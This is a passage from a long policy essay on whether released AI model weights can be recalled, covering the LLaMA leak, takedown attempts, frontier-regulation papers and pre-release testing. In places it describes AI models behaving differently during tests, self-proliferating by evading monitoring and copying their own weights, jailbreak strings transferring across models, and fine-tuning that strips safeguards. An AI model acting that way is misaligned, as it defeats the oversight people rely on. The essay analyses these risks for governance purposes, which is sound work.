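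Delangue favored keeping the model partly because it had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient thought the result meant little. The models compared do worse than random guessing on the test's multiple-choice questions because they have learned popular myths, so a model can gain points just by forgetting some of what it learned. If that explanation is right, researchers lost less from GPT-4chan's removal than Hugging Face had first supposed.

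### Leaks from two restricted releases

Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, first as a hosted model and then as weights. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. The company did not try to withdraw them, since it already intended to publish them, and it did so that August. But the period in which it could still have decided against release ended early. That period was short by Solaiman's standards, since she thinks serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

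The LLaMA leak mattered more because Meta had not planned to publish the weights for everyone. LLaMA was a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered them on 24 February 2023 to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. The models were much smaller than GPT-3 but outperformed it on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

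A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent download link on 4chan. BitTorrent lets everyone who downloads a file also pass pieces of it to others. No central server holds the file, so there is none to shut down. CyberScoop found several torrents in circulation within days, and someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its LLaMA page on GitHub. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

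Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. By then, people could get the weights without going through that process.

The invented example from earlier shows how much a leak can reduce the value of restricted sharing. In that example, hosted access that the developer could revoke was worth 11, and waiting for one period was worth 9. Suppose the developer instead sends the weights to approved researchers who would delete them if asked, and that their use is worth as much as everyone's, which is a generous assumption. Sharing the weights is then also worth 11, unless somebody leaks the file during the first period. After a leak, a harmful model would stay in circulation, and the total falls to 4, the same as for publication. Sending out the weights is therefore better than waiting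 only if the chance of a leak is below 2 in 7, or about 29%. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the overall chance exceeds that limit with 34 recipients.

### Meta's takedown requests

In a copyright notice dated 20 March, 17 days after the link appeared on 4chan, Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights. Other users had made copies of it, known as forks. Meta's agent checked a sample of these and wrote that all or most of the forks were infringing too. GitHub removed the whole network of 403 repositories.

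In *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced that Meta had also requested the takedown of a LLaMA Space, a small web application that a user had published on the site. Hugging Face asked the user and Meta to state their cases publicly. Delangue warned users not to upload the weights.

These requests worked quickly where a company hosted the material and wanted to stay within the law, but they did not affect the torrents. GitHub also acted on Meta's assertion that it owned the rights, although people still dispute whether copyright protects model weights at all, since a program calculates them from text that other people wrote.

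The licence probably had a more lasting effect than the takedowns, because a business could not safely build a product on a leaked model licensed only for research.

### Tools and derived models

About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. It did this partly by storing each weight less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The program contained none of Meta's weights, so Meta could not use a copyright claim over the weights against it.

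The program was a complementary technology of the kind Shevlane had warned about. On the day Meta sent LLaMA to researchers, hardly anyone could have run it without specialised equipment. A month later, many more people could run the same weights. A developer that assesses a model before release therefore has to guess how easy it will become to run.

In mid-March researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a chatbot they had made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They had generated the examples with one of OpenAI's hosted models, so Alpaca was also a case of copying a hosted model through its answers. They put a demonstration online but soon took it down because of false and troubling answers and rising costs. They had already published the examples and the training code, so anyone with the leaked weights could still build something very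 similar.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee examining AI, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) called the leak regrettable but predictable. They argued that a company can update a hosted model when people abuse it, whereas open models "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors". Legislators were now making the irreversibility claim that research papers had made earlier.

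The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own servers, which would have been a form of structured access. They did not ask Meta to stop sharing models. They agreed that access to the full model allows research that closed systems do not, and that without it a few large companies might dominate AI.

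The senators' best point was that Meta should have foreseen the leak. The risk assessment for a gated release should cover the case in which everyone gets the weights. They found no sign of such an assessment in LLaMA's documentation.

The senators also made a weaker complaint, that LLaMA would write a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, whereas ChatGPT refused. ChatGPT had been further trained to decline such requests, while LLaMA was a raw model that continues whatever text it receives. The comparison shows that Meta had added few safeguards, but a version of LLaMA that refused would have been just as hard to recall. The misuse that the senators could cite was also fairly mild at that point, such as people automating their Tinder conversations.

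Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Experts quoted in the article saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. People still had to fill in a form and accept the terms, but they no longer had to be researchers.

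Llama 2 included chat versions that Meta had trained to decline harmful requests. This partly addressed the senators' complaint about safeguards, at least for users who left them in place. The rest of their argument applied even more to Llama 2 than to LLaMA, since Meta was now deliberately making the weights widely available.

The leak may have contributed to Meta's decision to release Llama 2's weights. After March 2023 the restrictions on LLaMA fell mainly on people who obeyed them, which weakened the case for keeping them. But Llama 2 was a new model that Meta could have kept on its servers, and the company also had commercial reasons for openness. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success.

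### Attempts to withdraw models since 2023

In April 2024, Microsoft made a much faster attempt to withdraw a model. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

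Microsoft said it withdrew the model because it had missed a procedural step, not because anyone had found the model dangerous, so the failed withdrawal may have done no harm. But the failure is a bad sign for any plan to publish weights and delete them if something goes wrong. The developer would have to notice the problem and act before other people downloaded them, and here a few hours was too slow.

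Meta has since relied on its licence. The Llama 3 licence, as ConductAtlas explains, lets Meta end the agreement after any breach and then requires the user to delete every copy, including derived models. In May 2026, according to the website Techyon, a project called Heretic removed its Llama derivatives from all the repositories it controlled after a legal notice on Meta's behalf. If that account is accurate, this is the closest of these cases to a successful recall. It still required Meta to find the project and the project to comply, and it did not affect copies that other people had downloaded.

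Withdrawing a hosted model is different because the developer can cut off everyone's access. AI Central's *Grounded* describes what happened to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals because it feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the model off for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., requests to the model returned an error.

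That took less than five hours and needed no cooperation from users. It also shows the drawback of revocable access. People who had done nothing wrong lost the model because of a directive that gave no specific details of the danger. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer would have kept it. Advocates of open weights would count that as a benefit, but the same property makes withdrawal fail.

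Meta could not monitor use of the leaked LLaMA weights the way Anthropic monitors use of Claude. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had banned and reported accounts that used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and had used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

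None of the attempts to withdraw weights removed every copy, but the known cases are not a random sample. Reporters write about famous models, which people rush to save. If a developer deleted an obscure model and none of the few people who had downloaded it kept a copy, the model would in practice be gone and nobody would write about it. The cases are therefore strong evidence that popular weights survive removal, but only weak evidence that obscure ones do. This limitation may not matter much for a policy on dangerous models, since people who want to misuse a model have a reason to keep it.

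### How long a published model matters

People may stop using a model even if copies of it are permanent. Llama 2 replaced LLaMA for most purposes within five months, and newer models have replaced Llama 2. This turnover limits the damage that an old file can do.

This effect can change a decision. The earlier example about delay (monthly benefits of 9 and harm of 7, a copy due in six months, defences that cut later harm by a tenth) assumed constant use, so the delay eventually prevented enough harm to outweigh the lost net benefits. If better models instead halve the use of this one every six months, starting now, a six-month delay loses about 9.2 in net benefits and prevents only about 3.2 of harm, however long the copies survive. The defences would have to cut the later harm by nearly 29% to offset that loss.

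Obsolescence is less reassuring when the danger comes from what a model can do rather than how it compares with others. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent letter in 2023 can still write one in 2026. People drop old models because better ones exist, and if the better ones are also open-weight, wrongdoers who switch become more capable. The total harm may then grow even as the old model's share of it shrinks.

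People may also keep an old model because it has an unusual ability. GPT-4chan was not especially capable, but it wrote in a particular style without further work, and newer general-purpose models trained to be polite were not a direct substitute. The same would hold for a model that had learned something hazardous that later developers removed from their training data. Its users would have no reason to switch, and neither its original developer nor the makers of newer models could force them to.

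## Mid-2023: Papers on frontier AI regulation argue for checks before release

When LLaMA leaked, researchers were already drafting rules for models more dangerous than any then in use. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) described how developers could test a model for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) proposed that governments make developers assess these more dangerous models before deploying them, and perhaps require a licence.

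Seven people worked on both papers. The July paper lists 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, with a note that they do not all endorse every claim. The 24 include Jess Whittlestone, who had described the access ratchet in 2019, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI.

### Three problems

Anderljung and colleagues worried that frontier AI could gain dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They did not think any deployed model had these abilities yet, but thought it prudent to assume the next generation might. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation, which mostly covers particular uses such as policing or medicine, would not be enough.

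The first is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers use more data and computing, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Critics reply that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show gradual progress. Anderljung and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing results, such as whether a car crashes, are often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which finer measure would predict them. Abilities can also grow after release, when users fine-tune a model, connect it to tools or find better ways to prompt it.

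The second reason is that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model. Users keep finding prompts that get around trained refusals, and the same model skill can often be used for good or bad purposes.

The third is proliferation, since many more people can afford to run a leading model than to train one. Anderljung and colleagues give five examples of how quickly capabilities spread but do not claim that these are typical. Anyone could use Nvidia's face generator StyleGAN as soon as the company published it in February 2019, and fake social media accounts with its faces appeared later that year. LLaMA leaked within about a week. Stanford's Alpaca imitated ChatGPT after about three months but did not match it. Google DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Another group reproduced DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 and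 published its version after two years.

These examples need different remedies. A rule about publishing weights would have applied to StyleGAN and the AlphaFold copy, while better security might have protected LLaMA. Neither would have stopped DeepMind from training Gopher, but that gave only one more company a model of that class and did not make one widely available to criminals.

### Standards, reporting and licences

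Anderljung and colleagues propose that experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives develop safety standards together, and that governments later make some of them compulsory. Regulators could get the information they need through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. Companies could begin by certifying themselves, but Anderljung and colleagues doubt this would be enough. A contributor to the paper made the same point for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

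A regulator could fine companies that break the standards or require a licence in advance. A deployment licence would work roughly like drug approval, in that the developer would have to show that it meets the standards before offering the model widely. A development licence would apply before training and could require protection against theft. Anderljung and colleagues thought one might be needed because thieves can take a model before its release and because companies use new models internally first. They compared it to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need for test flights. They wanted to reserve licences for the highest-risk activities and warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

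The paper's initial standards are a risk assessment before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment rules that depend on the assessed risk, and continued monitoring. Its example of such deployment rules has four risk levels. The paper does not specify at which levels a developer could publish the weights, but the rules for each level largely determine this, as the last column shows.

| Assessed risk | Example | Proposed treatment | Could the weights be public? |
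|---|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions | Yes |
| None found, but notable uncertainty | Assistant that reads and combines scientific papers at human level | Limits on passing weights to high-risk parties, careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months | Not during the monitoring |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Assistant that helps design vaccines but could predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks, limits on fine-tuning, banned uses, monitoring | No, because only a host can apply these |
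| Severe risks that nobody can reliably reduce | Assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment, possible deletion | No |

The second level matters most for open weights, because a developer would have to withhold a model's weights even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. The developer would in effect host the model first and publish the weights later if nothing went wrong, which did better than immediate publication in the earlier hypothetical example.

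### What the paper says about open-sourcing

Anderljung and colleagues use "open-source" as broadly as Seger and colleagues do, and discuss open-sourcing mainly in one paragraph of their section on proliferation. They write that it was common and usually unregulated, and that it "can be an important public good" because it lowers costs, helps academics study large models and makes developers easier to hold to account. But they add that frontier models may need more restrictive handling, and that it may be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary from GovAI, where Anderljung works, is firmer and calls non-proliferation of frontier models essential for safety.

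Like Jeremy Howard in 2019, the papers compare holding back a model with keeping a software flaw private for a while. But no patch marks the end of the delay for a model, so its length depends on who decides that deployment is safe and on what evidence.

Irreversibility comes up mostly in the footnotes. According to a footnote in the section on unexpected capabilities, people may not learn how important it was to contain a model "until after it has already been open-sourced, reproduced, or stolen". According to another, in the section on monitoring, new restrictions on a deployed model "may only be possible if the model has not yet proliferated", which is given as a key reason for staged release and structured access. That section's last recommendation is that developers keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model quickly, for example "by not open-sourcing models until doing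 so appears sufficiently safe".

The remaining references are brief. Anderljung and colleagues mention open-sourcing as a way to deploy a model and, along with theft, as a way for it to spread. They also quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a licensing system under which companies could not freely share sufficiently capable models around the world. In an appendix, they discuss developers who continue training a published model.

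Anderljung and colleagues state in passing that releasing model weights cannot be undone, and they build on this claim without arguing for it. That is reasonable, since the claim is easy to check and LLaMA had just illustrated it. They argue at length that people may discover the danger late, which is the other half of the reasoning.

Most of the proposal would still be justified if developers could recall released weights. Reporting duties and outside scrutiny do not depend on release being irreversible, and hosted models also need testing because they can do harm before anyone switches them off. The restraint on publishing weights would lose much of its justification. The case for a development licence would also be weaker, because the main worry about theft is that nobody can recover stolen weights.

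### Why the check has to come first

The combined argument is that people may discover a model's dangerous capabilities only after its release. A developer that hosts the model can then restrict or withdraw it, but one that has published the weights cannot. Any protection the developer provides must therefore be in place before it publishes the weights.

The invented numbers from earlier illustrate how much this raises the value of a test. Each period with a safe model is worth +10 and each period with a harmful one is worth −70. The chance of harm is 0.1, and whether the model is harmful becomes clear after the first of two periods. Suppose the developer can run a quick test before release and shelves any model that fails.

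| Expected value over two periods | No test | Test catches half of harmful models | Same test also fails 30% of safe models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 4 | 11 | 5.6 |
| Revocable hosted access | 11 | 14.5 | 9.1 |

The test adds 7 to the value of publishing and 3.5 to the value of hosting, because an undetected harmful model does damage for two periods if its weights are public and for only one if the developer hosts it. When false alarms are frequent, the test is still worth running before publication but not before hosting, so open weights face a stricter standard in this example.

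The argument works only if tests are moderately good. A test that caught every harmful model and passed every safe one would make both rows worth 18, so it would not matter that a release is permanent. A test that caught nothing would add nothing to either row. Stressing that capabilities are unpredictable therefore strengthens the case for hosting, but weakens the case for publishing a model because it passed a test.

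### What a developer can correct afterwards

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 30 September 2023) gives the most detailed account of the controls a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. It adapts incident response from computer security to cases in which a dangerous model gets past the checks before release or a model becomes dangerous later. It lists five kinds of correction: restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down.

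Publishing the weights rules out the first two, and the other three then depend largely on the cooperation of whoever holds a copy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore say that their framework does not apply to open-source models, for which the restrictions are "largely unenforceable". Their first recommendation to developers is to keep control over access to their models, and they ask policymakers to explore whether the law could require this for high-risk models.

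They call the theft of a model's weights "irreversible" and compare it to a hosted model sending someone instructions for making a pathogen. They therefore suggest that filters automatically block such answers before the user sees them. A developer that hosts its model still needs to check it before release, but can also check each answer.

In one of their invented scenarios, the weights of a company's strongest model leak, and people use the model to devise attacks that get past the filters on a competitor's hosted model. The competitor shuts its service down, obtains a copy of the leaked model, trains its defences against it and reopens. Controlling its own model thus gives a company less protection when a strong public model exists, although the defender also benefits from having the weights, as the Grover group argued in 2019.

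An appendix to the same report suggests that some misuse could still be stopped after a model's weights are published. Most large-scale use of AI runs on computers rented from cloud companies. These companies could detect a harmful service, identify who runs it and switch it off, even if it uses an open-weight model. This might stop a fraud that depends on millions of messages, but it would not stop someone who needs only one machine and a few answers.

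A company hosting a model also has to be willing to withdraw it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to shut down a model if doing so would break their customers' products and send those customers to less cautious competitors. They recommend agreeing on fallback systems in advance. Anderljung and colleagues propose avoiding uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous.

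### How much could tests find?

Shevlane and colleagues divide the tests into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Alignment evaluations measure whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. The researchers suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses them or the model itself behaves badly.

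That assumption suits open weights especially well, because people who download a model can remove its refusals. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that testing a finished model may reveal little about the base model, particularly after safety training, and recommend testing throughout development. They advise testers to use fine-tuning and better prompting to bring out hidden abilities. Without this, a test before publication would not measure the modified version that determined wrongdoers will use.

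In 2023 such testing had barely begun. ARC Evals, a group of outside evaluators, had examined whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and acquire resources. O'Brien and colleagues report that the models did not appear able to do so, but completed many of the necessary steps. OpenAI and its outside testers had checked GPT-4's hacking skills and whether it could buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word, to measure how well models can manipulate people. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the methods were at an early stage and had many shortcomings, including a lack of standard procedures and too much reliance on the evaluator's judgement.

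The best evidence that tests can miss a model's abilities came from GPT-3. Many months after its release in June 2020, researchers found that it solved problems much better when prompted to reason step by step, so a careful evaluation at release would probably have underestimated it. But this example concerns general problem-solving, and there was no case yet of testers missing a severely dangerous ability. Shevlane and colleagues add that testers cannot anticipate every threat or every tool that people will later connect to a model, and that a model able to recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

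They proposed increasing a model's exposure gradually as evidence of its safety grows, and continuing to review it so that the developer can adjust or end the deployment at any time. A developer can follow that plan with a hosted model. It can also follow the early steps and then publish the weights, but further review is much less useful after that because the weights can't be recalled.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats that even strong assessments before deployment may miss risks, but it draws directly on work by O'Brien and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. If David Krueger's 2026 testimony about the limits of testing is right, failing a test is a good reason to withhold a model's weights, but passing one is a much weaker reason to publish them.

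### Objections to licensing

Anderljung and colleagues raised many of the objections themselves. One was regulatory capture: regulators would have to learn about the technology from the companies they regulate, which might then shape the rules in their own favour. Among other remedies, the paper proposes independent expertise, a wide range of interests in rule-making and a waiting period before officials can join the industry. The same concern applies to the paper, since several of its authors worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would benefit from rules that favour hosted models. This does not make the reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely the premises that suit those companies.

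Licences could also concentrate power in the few companies that hold them, or give governments a tool to abuse. To limit these risks, Anderljung and colleagues propose action against abuses of market dominance, public support for access to low-risk systems, and institutional checks on the regulator. These aims are sensible, but they depend on institutions that did not exist, whereas a licensing requirement would take effect on the day it became law.

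To protect small developers, they suggested subsidies and a clear exemption, for example one covering models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Training at that scale would have cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone, far beyond a university's budget. They also worried that somebody could train an exempt model further and take it over the limit, so they floated minimal requirements for open-sourcing models one or two orders of magnitude below it. At the same price per operation, those requirements would reach down to models costing about $1 million. Small developers would then face rules for publishing weights that they would not face for hosting their models. The loophole seems too narrow to justify this. Anyone who starts from a published model at a tenth of the limit still has to pay for the other nine-tenths, and a regulator could count the inherited computing against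 them.

Premature rules could also become fixed before anyone understands the technology. Anderljung and colleagues thanked Howard for his comments on their paper, and fast.ai, the group he co-founded, published a critique, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It favours openness, humility and broad consultation, with responses that can change as people learn more. Like the argument for checks before release, this appeals to option value: society should avoid committing itself to a licensing system while so much is uncertain. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that timing matters greatly and that rules need regular updating, but thought uncertainty should not prevent immediate action. Unlike the release of weights, a licensing law is reversible, although companies that hold licences would have a reason to oppose its repeal.

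Developers might also move to countries with looser rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggest regulating which models people in a country may use, since companies will comply to reach a large market. This should work for a company that sells hosted access. It works much less well for open weights, because a developer abroad can publish them without seeking customers in the country, and people there can still download them.

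## September 2023: Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models states the argument in full

In their July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, Markus Anderljung and his co-authors discussed the publication of weights mainly in one paragraph and a few footnotes. "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models", which Elizabeth Seger and 21 co-authors submitted on 29 September, is entirely about this question. Seger and many of her co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and the others came mostly from universities, legal institutes and policy groups. Her co-authors included Anderljung and Aviv Ovadya, who had described the access ratchet in 2019. Toby Shevlane and Irene Solaiman commented on the text. None of the authors listed an AI developer as an employer, so the worry about self-interest is weaker than it was for the July paper.

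Seger and her co-authors concluded that for some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future, the risks of publishing the weights may outweigh the benefits. They argued that in such cases developers should not publish the weights, "at least not initially". They also wrote that openness had so far brought substantial net benefits in most software and AI development.

### Which models the argument covers

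"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" defines a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. It avoids the term "frontier model" because the frontier moves. A model that can help somebody build a weapon can still do so after rivals have overtaken it, so a rule that covered only the most advanced models would stop applying to older models that were still dangerous.

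*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued that a highly capable model becomes too risky to publish when it could cause extreme harm, defined as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Its examples included helping non-experts obtain biological weapons and giving criminals powerful new means of cyberattack. The kind of model it described was roughly what Anthropic had called AI Safety Level 3 ten days earlier, one that shows low-level autonomous abilities or substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse.

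"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" was less clear about when models that pose extreme risks would arrive. It called it prudent to assume that the next generation could pose such risks, but a footnote said that the paper did not claim existing models were too risky to open-source and made no prediction about the next generation. The two statements are compatible, since taking precautions against a risk doesn't require predicting that it will occur, but critics later argued about which one mattered.

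Some dangerous models fall outside the definition. Researchers had shown that ordinary drug-discovery software could be repurposed to help design chemical weapons, though it had no general abilities. Seger and colleagues urged care with such tools but left them outside the paper's scope.

### Where irreversibility enters

The introduction gives two reasons why publishing a model tends to be riskier than structured access. People can get round the developer's safeguards, and no methods "currently exist to reliably prevent this". People with enough skill and computing power can also fine-tune the model without oversight to strengthen or add dangerous abilities. A model that behaves well in tests behind an API may therefore behave badly once it is published.

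Seger and her co-authors make these two points first, then add that release "is irreversible" and that there is no "undo" function. In their discussion of harms, they say irreversibility makes the harms worse, and they return to it in two of their five recommendations.

The executive summary lists three main factors behind their concern: highly capable models could pose extreme risks, openness may help attackers more than defenders, and developers can pursue the goals of openness in safer ways. Irreversibility is not on the list, and the closest point, one of four reasons given for the second factor, is that developers struggle to get improvements adopted downstream.

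Irreversibility adds little to the case against publishing weights when the harm is a single catastrophe. In the invented example earlier, a harmful model did 70 of damage in each of two periods, so switching it off after the first saved 70. If it instead did all 140 at once, as an attack that starts an epidemic might, publishing would still be worth 4 (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 140), but so would revocable hosting, because the developer would learn of the danger too late. Hosting would be better only if the developer's safeguards prevented some of the harm, and if they stopped half of it, hosting would be worth 11. For sudden disasters, then, the stronger reason to withhold the weights is that users can remove the safeguards from a published model.

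Irreversibility matters more when people discover a danger before anyone exploits it. If a researcher finds a hazardous ability months before a terrorist group notices it, only a developer that hosts the model instead of releasing its weights can use those months to restrict it.

Irreversibility affects how sure a developer should be before publishing, while the other premises are about whether publication is dangerous. Irreversibility also explains the word "initially", since an unsure developer has a reason to start with the choice it can change.

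### The comparison with open-source software

Many advocates of open models argue by analogy with open-source software. Anyone can read the code, so more people find and fix its faults. Linux, an operating system that volunteers and companies improve together, competes with Windows and runs much of the world's cloud computing. Seger and colleagues accept this argument for software, but use Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to show why it may not hold for models.

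In that framework, openness suits software because attackers could often find the flaws anyway and automatic updates deliver a complete repair. Model flaws are harder to repair, for several reasons:

- Nobody understands the inner workings of large models well enough to locate the source of most failures.
- Some faults, such as bias, come from the training data, and it may be impossible to remove them all.
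- A model cannot reliably tell a malicious instruction hidden in a document from an ordinary one, and its answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a fix that works in testing may fail in use.
- Some misuse calls for changes in society rather than in the model.

Seger and her co-authors somewhat undercut their own contrast when they report, a page after praising automatic updates, that developers who build on open-source software more often than not fail to install patches, even where the licence requires it. Some do not know that a patch exists, and others find that the new version conflicts with the rest of their system. Both descriptions can be true, since a phone updates itself overnight while a program built into another company's product may stay unchanged for years.

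*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues more convincingly that some users will refuse safety updates. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability that the user may want to keep. The paper's example is someone who makes nude art with an image generator. The first version of Stable Diffusion had a safety filter that users could easily disable, so Stability AI removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions. Anyone who wanted to generate such images had a good reason to keep the first version.

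Nobody can recall a released model or an old, vulnerable version of an open-source program. They differ in who is harmed when an old copy stays in use. A company that runs outdated software has a reason to update because it mostly endangers itself and its customers, while a fraudster who keeps an outdated model endangers other people.

Attack software is a closer comparison than Linux. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a system's defences, which can also help attackers. Its makers cannot recall a criminal's copy, but the attacks in an old copy fail against patched machines.

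Some misuse of models resembles this. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix it, and that attack stops working for every copy of the model. No comparable update protects people from a new pathogen or a convincing fake voice on the telephone. The contrast with software is strongest for biology and deception and weakest for hacking. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion about attackers and defenders tentative, and say the balance will vary with the model and its use.

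Honest users fall in between. A bank whose customer-service model obeys instructions hidden in emails wants the flaw fixed as much as any software user. But if the bank has fine-tuned its copy, a corrected version of the original model does not repair that copy. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

The lack of reliable safeguards was more serious because models cost far less to use than to build. Seger and her co-authors estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents to run. Even at 6 cents each, $1.7 million would pay for about 28 million prompts, and someone attacking critical infrastructure might need only a few useful answers. They also thought a graduate-level course in machine learning gave someone enough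 knowledge to fine-tune a model.

Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards of others. In July 2023 researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model to compute strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were not public.

Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Some train a model so that removing its refusals would take nearly as much work as training it again. Others try to make a trained model forget hazardous knowledge, a method called unlearning. A third approach keeps the knowledge out from the start, as Stability AI did with images. Seger and colleagues recommended this approach in 2023, arguing that a missing ability is often safer than a removable safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues proposed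 applying it to language models by filtering their pretraining text.

Other researchers dispute how well the filtering resists tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that changing how a model's weights are expressed mathematically, which takes little compute, can reproduce the apparent resistance without the filtering. The paper argues that the ease of retraining depends on more than how much information the developer removed, and suggests that once this is taken into account, filtering may contribute little or nothing to tamper resistance.

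Unlearning has fared no better. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it has tended to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and modest further training has defeated the leading methods. Even successful removal may not be enough, since a user can put the missing information into the prompt. Newer approaches that aim for mathematical guarantees have not yet worked on frontier models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes built-in safeguards as promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

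Developers now have several methods that may make tampering harder, but none is reliable, so the 2023 statement still holds. With a reliable method, released copies would still be permanent, but they would be much less worrying because nobody could use them to cause harm. The remaining concern would be harmful abilities that the developer had not known to remove.

### Autonomous models

Seger and her co-authors were concerned mainly with what people would do with published models. They divided the risks into malicious use and the spread of unresolved flaws. Their examples of malicious use were influence operations, surveillance, scams, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

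Seger and colleagues briefly discuss "self-proliferation", a model's ability to evade monitoring, to acquire money and computing power without anyone's consent, or to copy its own weights out of the developer's control. They call these abilities "more speculative" but think they could contribute to extreme risks, especially in a model built into critical infrastructure. They mention self-proliferation once more, in a list of flaws that could spread from a published model to products other developers build on it.

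Two of their three examples fit hosted models better than published ones. A model needs to escape monitoring only if someone is monitoring it, and copying its own weights off a company's servers gains it little if those weights are already on thousands of other computers. So the possibility of self-copying is partly a reason to doubt that hosted models can be recalled. The concern with open-weight models is instead that a user could run one with tools and money but no supervision, and that if it then spread, its developer could not switch it off.

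Neither side gave this much attention at the time. Kapoor and colleagues, who defended many of the benefits of openness, treated AI takeover scenarios as speculative and outside the scope of their paper. The 2023 dispute over irreversibility was therefore mostly about criminals, terrorists and hostile states that keep a copy of a model. People who think models may become dangerous without human direction have a further reason for caution, but Seger and her co-authors did not rely on it.

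### The benefits of openness and the proposed substitutes

Much of the paper is about the benefits of openness. For each one, Seger and colleagues ask how much it depends on publishing the weights and whether developers could provide it in other ways.

| Benefit | Where publishing helps most | Where it helps less | Proposed substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Complex safety problems, which testers may find only by fine-tuning the model | Simple bugs, which a developer can fix once somebody reports them | Audits, outside testers who attack the model, staged release through an API, rewards for reporting faults |
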